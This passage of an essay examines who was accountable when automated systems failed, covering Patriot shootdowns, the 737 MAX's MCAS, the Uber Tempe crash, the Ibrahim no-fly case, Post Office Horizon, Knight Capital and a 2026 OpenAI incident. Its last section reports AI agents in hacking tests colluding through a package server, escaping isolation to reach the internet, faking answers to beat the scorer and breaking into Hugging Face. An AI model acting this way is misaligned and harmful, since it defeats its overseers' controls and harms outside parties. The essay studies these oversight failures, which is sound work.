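The director had authority over the shot, but he did not realise he was using it. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The standby rule was meant to put a person back in charge, but it left that person unsure which order was the decision to fire.

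The Army's investigators recommended a formal reprimand for the director because they thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But according to the official summary, reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary gave no details. The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, possibly because of the same interference.

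The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. That made it clear who owned the decision. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get approval, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war. They did not fire again, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

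### A low error rate and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile.

With that ratio, a very accurate system can still be dangerous. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only 11 targets, by Hawley's count, so about 18% of their engagements were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the 18% figure. To predict it, somebody would have needed the number of planned flights, which the air commanders had, and the software's error rate, which the Army and its contractor Raytheon were best placed to know.

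The Defense Science Board blamed poor communication links, a largely automatic way of operating suited to heavy missile attacks, and the encrypted identification system. That system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve and support" for a lasting fix. This sounds like a problem without an owner, although the board did not call it that. A shortage of money or a hard technical problem could also explain the neglect.

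In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that the Army and Raytheon settled Patriot's design before the soldiers who would use it had much chance to test it, and that by the time they could, changes were too expensive. Ding also warns against reading much into what official inquiries leave out, because military operators usually staff them and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the official investigators referred to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentioned the company that had developed the ship's combat system. So the fact that the Patriot findings don't mention ownership is weak evidence that ownership was clear.

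### How MCAS changed after its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. It had new engines, and its handling in some manoeuvres might not have met the rules without extra software, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

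MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly shortly after take-off. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the first crash killed 189 people and the second 157.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. According to the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing engineers assessed Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. During flight tests they found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall, so they extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. The FAA certified Revision E. The reviewers found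 no documented safety analysis of any version after Revision C.

Boeing did not repeat the analysis because its engineers considered high speed the more critical case. They also judged that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each. They assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, or twice that if the pilot took eight seconds.

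The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The reviewers found no studies to support it, and a NASA experiment with airline pilots had found much longer delays. On the accident flights, the same bad sensor reading also set off other alarms, which could easily distract a crew from the moving stabiliser.

The probability estimate had a similar weakness. Engineers had rated one MCAS failure "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. They counted the chance of the aircraft being in the relevant part of its flight envelope as 1 in 1,000, which left the system itself with a much easier target:

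1/10,000,000 ÷ 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance. Multiplying the two figures is reasonable if a failure matters only in unusual flight conditions. But a faulty sensor could make MCAS act in ordinary flight, and then the factor of 1,000 does not reduce the risk.

Boeing also assessed how failures could combine across the aircraft. It had judged that losing one angle sensor while the other gave false readings would be catastrophic. Because the analysis included this worst case, engineers did not redo it when they added MCAS. So they never examined false readings from one sensor alone, a milder failure that became deadly once MCAS could act on those readings.

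### Between Boeing and the regulator

The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf, a common arrangement in aviation. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this programme, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the safety documents related to MCAS, but later handed that right to Boeing.

FAA staff knew about MCAS, but information about it was scattered across documents and reached "disconnected groups". The agency received only summaries of Boeing's hazard assessments, too late to influence the design. Details such as the assumptions about pilots stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, so the FAA group that decided on training did not fully understand it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the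 details, the agency would probably have demanded a closer examination, which would probably have led to a safer design.

Formal ownership was clear, as the reviewers stated that Boeing was ultimately responsible for the design, for compliance and for delivering a safe product. Inside Boeing, it was harder to find someone with a view of the whole function. Each engineering team both designed its system and assessed its safety, and the reviewers could not tell whether an independent safety group coordinated the results. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how a change would affect the whole aircraft, but engineers could give them poor information if the documents were fragmented.

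Congressional investigators put more weight on misconduct. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST lists production pressures and a culture of concealment among the investigators' main explanations. Concealment is a different problem from unclear ownership, because even a regulator with full authority cannot assess a hazard that others hide from it.

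The decision to keep the aircraft flying between the crashes is even harder to blame on unclear ownership, because the FAA clearly had the authority to ground it in the United States and the duty to answer for its safety. In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The next month its analysts estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, or an average of one every three years if the fleet flew for 45 years. Despite this alarming estimate, the FAA made the bad decision to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

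### The car that waited a second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings in 2019.

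The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian. It kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each switch it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. But the system did not alert the operator when this delay began. At 40 miles per hour, the car travelled about 18 metres in that second.

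Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere. That left Vasquez as the main safeguard, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking at her phone. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car. Experiments by Skitka and Cymek suggest that a second person would have helped less than people might expect, though that person could have noticed Vasquez looking at her phone.

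Each choice looks more reasonable if another safeguard works. A one-second delay is less dangerous with an attentive operator, and disabling Volvo's automatic braking matters less if Uber's system brakes promptly. Somebody had to consider the choices together, but the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager responsible for risk assessment. Although the investigators identified this lack of an owner, they named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators had contributed, along with Herzberg's crossing and weak state oversight.

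An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the Tempe crash as an example in a method for mapping who is responsible for what. It warns that an operator can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for a machine's outputs, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Vasquez partly fits this description, because she could have watched the road but could not change the delay, the disabled brakes or the staffing. The US Navy also treated operators and designers differently after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's touchscreen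 controls had made it unclear which station was steering. Ding notes that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the people behind the software accountable.

### Investigators do not visit the systems that worked

Responsibility was shared in all these accidents, but that proves little unless we know how often it is shared in comparable systems that never have an accident. If several organisations share responsibility in 90% of the systems that have accidents and in 90% of those that don't, then sharing it does not make an accident more likely.

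Evidence from aviation suggests this is a serious problem. Most aviation authorities delegate some approvals to manufacturers. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that fatal airliner crashes had averaged only one per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The reviewers did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed sufficiently involved.

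Comparing two systems from the same project helps a little, because the company, regulator and budget pressures were the same. The 737 MAX also had new electronically controlled spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that reduce lift. The reviewers found that these appeared to meet all the flight requirements they checked. Unlike the spoilers, MCAS changed significantly during certification without a new safety analysis. This suggests that the danger comes from changes that nobody has to reassess, rather than from the number of organisations involved. But two systems on one aircraft are very little evidence, and MCAS also had more complicated effects.

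Ding offers an example of success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from its own development unit. When the software had trouble handling the extra traffic, the developers worked with its users to install several fixes within 12 hours. Unlike in the hospital with the infusion pumps, the people who could change the system were in direct contact with the people who knew what was wrong. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a planning error would have had less serious consequences than a mistaken missile launch.

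### Was it only obvious afterwards?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, and those who read the outcome judged it more likely than those who did not. Accident investigators always know the outcome. The officers who recommended a reprimand for the Patriot's tactical director knew there had been no ballistic missile, but he could not be sure of that at the time.

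Hindsight can also make an unowned hazard look more conspicuous than it was. The low-speed change to MCAS was one change in a certification project that produced many long documents. After two crashes, it seems obvious that somebody should have been responsible for reassessing it. Investigators can nearly always find an unassigned task that would have prevented an accident.

The best reply is evidence from before the accident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, and the Army presumably received other warnings that never came true. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reports that operational testing had also revealed the risk of a Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation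 missiles, and that nobody had corrected it or covered it in operators' training. During certification of the 737 MAX, European regulators recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures to them.

These warnings show that people could have foreseen the hazards, but not that a clear owner would have acted on the warnings. The Army had the authority to change how it used the Patriot, but chose to keep the automatic mode, which had seemed to work well in the 1991 Gulf War.

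### Would these systems have failed whoever was in charge?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody can fully predict, and are tightly coupled, meaning one failure causes another before people can intervene.

This directly challenges the idea that a good owner can control such a system. As Ding summarises the argument, tight coupling requires central authority because small problems spread quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, who understand what is happening. No way of assigning responsibility can fully meet both requirements. The Air Force faced this conflict when it centralised the decision to fire Patriots, which reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but left too little time to stop missiles.

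A named person in the right place can also be overwhelmed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for cruise missiles. A pilot had radioed for the ship to stop shooting, but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Some researchers reply that certain organisations run complex and dangerous systems safely for years. Hawley's examples of these "high-reliability organisations" include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. Such organisations pay close attention to small errors, and when something unexpected happens they move authority to whoever has the relevant expertise. Authority can move this way without one permanent owner, but everyone must know who may decide what. Hawley did not think Patriot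 units met this standard, partly because the Army moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

Ding objects that many supposedly normal accidents were not surprising enough to fit Perrow's theory. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its timing had drifted because it had run continuously for so long. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for long periods. Putting someone in charge of sharing what the soldiers knew about how they used the system, and what the engineers knew about the error, might have prevented those deaths.

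Even if accidents are inevitable, their frequency matters. Suppose a system has a serious accident once every ten years on average, and clear ownership would halve the rate. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident would be about 99% without a clear owner and 92% with one. Perrow could fairly call an accident almost inevitable in both cases, but the expected number would fall from five to two and a half.

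People also choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor, and Uber disabled a second braking system. An owner with authority over the design could have rejected either choice or kept the system out of use. Perrow's argument applies better to the F/A-18, where a false radar track, a standby rule and an ambiguous order combined in a way that would have been hard to predict. But commanders had already lost one aircraft to the automatic system and decided to leave it on.

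## Why can nobody justify the decision when it is challenged?

When a watchlist wrongly keeps a traveller off a flight, there is usually no investigation like the one that follows an airliner crash, in which government investigators can question the people who built, approved and flew the plane. The traveller has to challenge the decision alone, and may find that every organisation involved can describe its own part but none can justify the result.

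### Explaining an output, and justifying its use

Suppose a patient's family asks why the hospital's security tool disconnected the pump server. The vendor could reply that a software update had produced traffic like an intruder's. That explains the tool's output, but not why the hospital let it disconnect medical equipment without human approval. Bovens's definition of accountability covers justifying conduct as well as explaining it. To justify the disconnection, someone at the hospital would have to give the reasons for allowing it and show that the hospital had weighed the risk of a false alarm. That person would also need the power to change the outcome in response to a good objection.

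People can justify using something they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and can defend this with trials that measured the benefits and side effects. A hospital could similarly defend an opaque model if it had measured how often the model was wrong and decided that the errors were tolerable.

A person who challenges a decision may not be satisfied to hear that the system is usually right. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares two ways of applying for a loan. An applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons, mention a fact that the adviser overlooked, and complain to a supervisor. An automated system can take in only the kinds of information its designers allowed for. Goetze argues that this matters however accurate the system is, because even accurate systems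 make some errors. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of dealing with people, who can also refuse to give reasons or invent them afterwards.

### One wrongly completed form

In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, for several terrorist watchlists. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), agents were supposed to tick the lists on the form on which a person should *not* appear, but Kelley ticked the lists he wanted her on. Those lists covered extra airport screening, visa checks, and information for Canada and Australia. He left the other two boxes blank, which put Ibrahim on the no-fly list and a border inspection list.

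The form went to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers with staff from several agencies. It keeps a central database and exports each entry to the lists that other organisations use, but does not tell people that they are listed. The evidence behind an entry is stored separately, in a classified database.

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. United Airlines had to refuse her a seat because she was on the no-fly list, and its staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At around the same time, the Terrorist Screening Center decided that she did not belong on the list and removed her, and she flew the next day.

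Ibrahim was removed from one list, but her visa was still at risk. On 3 January a State Department official wrote to a colleague about a stack of visas, including hers, that the office planned to revoke because of FBI entries. The entries contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn why the FBI was investigating someone, the official had to contact the agent on each case, and agents often did not call back. The office therefore decided to treat the existence of an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible for a visa.

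The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. Another official guessed she would probably qualify for a new one, but said the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". Kelley's error may not have caused the revocation, because he had meant to alert visa officials anyway. But the officials who made the decision could not say what she was supposed to have done.

### Nine years to find out why

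In March 2005 Ibrahim asked the Transportation Security Administration to review her case. Almost a year later, after she had sued, it replied that agencies had changed her records if they needed correcting, but it did not say whether any had been changed.

Officials removed Ibrahim from the central database in 2006, restored her in March 2007, removed her again two months later, and restored her in 2009 under a secret exception to the usual standard of evidence. The trial produced no explanation for the 2007 changes. Kelley learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, nearly nine years after he made it.

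In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled that the government had violated Ibrahim's right to due process. He compared a wrong entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because correcting the central database did not automatically correct the copies. He ordered the agencies to trace the error through all their databases, correct it, confirm under oath that they had done so, and tell Ibrahim that she was no longer on the no-fly list. In the version of the ruling that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California released that February, part of the government's admission that she was not a threat was still blacked out.

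The government did not appeal against the judgment, according to *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020) on the campaign site Papers, Please!, but a dispute over legal fees lasted almost seven more years. Ibrahim's law firm had worked without pay, hoping to recover its costs if it won. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Alsup awarded it about $420,000 in fees, almost 90% less than it had claimed. An appeals court overturned that award in 2019, and SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Ibrahim* notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's challenge. The case ended in December 2020 with a settlement. Few travellers could pay for this much legal work, so most errors of this kind may never be examined so thoroughly.

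### Who could vouch for Horizon?

Subpostmasters run local branches of the British Post Office and are responsible for the money in them. From 1999, the accounting software Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money, but faults in the software could also produce a shortfall. In its first volume, the public inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, as reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). Some 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

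Fujitsu was best placed to say whether a particular figure was right. The inquiry found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had "bugs, errors and defects". Others brought the prosecutions, but BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that the cases depended on technical evidence Fujitsu controlled.

The Post Office investigated subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them itself, using figures from Horizon, a system that another company had built. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that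 the government's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

Subpostmasters could see a shortfall but not the fault that might have caused it. In 2019 the High Court also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmasters knowing. Subpostmasters therefore had to answer for the figures, although they were the people least able to check them.

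### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

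A defendant could in theory produce that evidence, but a subpostmaster would have needed technical records that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

The presumption that computers work properly holds for most computers most of the time, but prosecutors look only at the accounts that show a shortfall, and errors can be much more common among those. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. The software is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of all the shortfalls are false. The Patriot's mistakes were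 similarly rare per flight but common per engagement.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 on whether the presumption should change. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not finished either. It published its volume on human suffering and compensation in July 2025. A year later, Williams (2026) reported in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together, after the people they criticise have had a chance to respond. Its conclusions about who was to blame are therefore incomplete.

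Williams has also lacked the power to question everyone he wanted to. The Post Office's former head of legal affairs, who lives in Australia, gave a written statement but no oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate way to compel her to testify, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

Efforts to compensate postmasters for the Post Office scandals have moved faster than efforts to explain what happened. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports payments of about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026.

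### Treating an output as somebody else's fact

The two cases involve very different systems, but in both, organisations acted on a result as if someone else had already checked it.

| Who acted | What they did | What they took as given |
|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | Refused Ibrahim a seat and called the police | The entry on the no-fly list |
| State Department | Revoked her visa | The FBI's reasons for opening an investigation |
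| Post Office | Prosecuted subpostmasters | The shortfall that Horizon calculated |
| Criminal courts | Convicted them | That Horizon was working |

Some of this trust is unavoidable, because an airline clerk cannot investigate terrorism and a court cannot inspect every computer. The trust becomes dangerous when the person relying on a result has no practical way to question whoever produced it.

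A result can also seem more certain each time another organisation copies it. An official who finds the same name on three watchlists may think three agencies suspect the person, when two only copied the first.

A request to confirm someone's identity can turn into a refusal as it passes between organisations. Ibrahim's eldest daughter, an American citizen, planned to fly from Kuala Lumpur to testify at the trial in 2013. An automated check matched her to a record meant for foreigners whom immigration officials might refuse entry. Border officers realised within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, and wanted someone to confirm her identity at check-in. Their colleagues then emailed an airline under the heading "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST", but the message only recommended that the airline call when she arrived. She missed her flight and never testified, although the government corrected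 her record the next day.

### Did secrecy and the presumption do the damage?

Ibrahim's no-fly entry arguably had an owner all along, since the Terrorist Screening Center controlled the database and removed her almost at once. On that view, secrecy caused most of her later trouble. The appeals court's 2019 opinion, which the U.S. Department of Justice reprinted with its petition to the Supreme Court, supports this. It describes how government lawyers objected or gave instructions not to answer more than 200 times during questioning, and did not admit the mistake until 2013.

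Secrecy also explains why nobody could justify the later visa refusals to her. Alsup read the classified information behind them and found that, if accurate, it would warrant a refusal. That information was separate from Kelley's mistake, and even a named owner could not have revealed it. Alsup accepted that the government needs to keep watchlists secret, because warning everyone on them would help terrorists, but he saw no such reason to hide a wrongly completed form.

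Officials themselves knew little, and secrecy towards the public does not explain why. The visa official gave up trying to get an answer from another part of the same government because the agents were hard to reach. Secrecy also did not prevent the FBI from asking Kelley in 2005 why he had put a student on the no-fly list. If someone had been responsible for answering questions about the entry, one conversation might have revealed the mistake.

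The objection is more persuasive for Horizon, because naming an owner does little good if the owner would rather defend the system than examine it. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute and could have stopped, so it fairly clearly owned those decisions. It later spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. TechMarketView (2025) quotes Williams's warning that later volumes will show "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by both the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions.

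Keeping the old rule of evidence might have helped more, because prosecutors would have had to find someone willing to vouch for Horizon. But that person would probably have come from Fujitsu or the Post Office, and the check could easily have become a formality. Unclear ownership still mattered, though more narrowly, because the Post Office could prosecute without understanding the software, using evidence that Fujitsu could supply without deciding whom to prosecute.

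### What a useful record would contain

An ordinary log of Horizon's results would have listed every shortfall without showing which were real. A better record would show who or what produced a result, what it was based on, and who later relied on it. Justifying the decision would also require a record of the reasons for the rule, the error rate the organisation expected, and the names of whoever accepted that risk and whoever can reverse the decision.

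*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that could provide the first part of this for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent or robot signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The system stores the messages so that anyone can detect whether one was later changed or deleted.

After an accident, the software works backwards through these links. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then reruns events with some of the remaining commands changed, to find the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm. Each participant's degree of responsibility is

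1 ÷ (number of commands changed + number of other commands held fixed during the test).

If two robots each send a command that would have caused the accident alone, both commands have to change to prevent it, so each robot gets a score of 1/2. These scores are not shares of blame and need not add up to one. The software separately checks whether each participant broke a duty registered in advance. It can therefore report that a robot helped to cause an accident without breaking a duty, or broke one without affecting the outcome.

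Du and Chen tested this on language models that worked together on maths problems. They measured the gap between the reported and true degrees of responsibility (zero is perfect). Their system scored 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, their system blamed no one. The language models always named somebody, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

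These results partly reflect the test's design, because Du and Chen defined true responsibility with the same kind of formula that their system uses. The system also assumes that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. If a company uses an outside provider's model, exact reruns may be impossible, and the system can then offer only statistical evidence.

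A signed record would have helped Ibrahim in some ways. It would have linked Kelley's form to every list it was copied into, so officials could have found and corrected each one. If Kelley had also had to state that he intended extra screening, software could have detected that the boxes he ticked did not match. But the signature alone would have proved only that the form was his, not that it was correct. In Horizon's case, signatures could have revealed when Fujitsu staff rather than a subpostmaster changed an account, but a false balance that the software calculated would still have carried a valid signature.

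Du and Chen also prove a more general limit. If an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake, no test that relies only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

The verdict also depends on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the registered standard and kept the facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They intend the system to inform, not replace, the judgement of courts and insurers. In the hospital, it could show that the security team's threshold helped to disconnect the pump server, but it could find the team at fault only if somebody had already given the team a duty to ask which machines were treating patients.

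## Why do warnings fail to stop a faulty automated system?

The US government took nearly nine years to discover that an FBI agent had filled in Rahinah Ibrahim's form incorrectly. Other automated systems do their damage in minutes or days, so people can limit it only by stopping the system. A warning leads to this only if someone receives it, understands it, has the authority to stop the system, and expects to answer for leaving it on. An owner has the authority and the duty to answer, but may not receive or understand the warning.

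### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The case is useful because regulators worked out in detail who could have stopped the program and when. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

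The program, called SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the customer's order. In July 2012 Knight added new code so that its customers could join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. No colleague checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

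Power Peg was no longer safe to run. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and it was nobody's job to act on them.

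When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

### Could anyone have pulled the plug?

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the software did not stop trading when the account went over it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit either, so whoever was watching had to remember it. The account also held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each one had come from.

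Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and left its technology team to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

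Without that guidance, disconnecting SMARS was frightening for an engineer. It would have cut off customers, and the engineer might have been wrong. Looking for the bug felt safer, but it cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute.

Unclear authority is only part of the explanation, because the orders went out too fast for people to control. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. If they all passed through the account with the $2 million limit, they exceeded that limit in about a second. An automatic cut-off would have worked far better than any manager, and most of the SEC's criticism concerns missing controls of this kind.

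Someone still had to decide that SMARS needed a cut-off, and Knight already had a reason to consider one. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The chief executive was formally responsible for asking, because he had to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the SEC's rule on market access. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice. The reviews supporting the certificate did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

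Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under that rule.

### OpenAI's agents and the message board

Knight's staff had less than an hour to act once the orders began. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, first noticed a sign of trouble more than six weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026.

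OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

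The exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Before these tests, agents in training runs had already discovered they could leave one another notes on the package server, and by late May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Staff noticed signs of trouble four times.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
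|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the package server | Staff took the server offline, and tests resumed on a repaired one on 7 July |
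| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to the package server | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to fake answers to the exercises, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how to get the fakes past the automatic scorer. But the agreement with OpenAI excluded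 its safeguards and response from the inquiry, so most of what is publicly known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible, after investigating the 19 July alert.

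### Where each warning stopped

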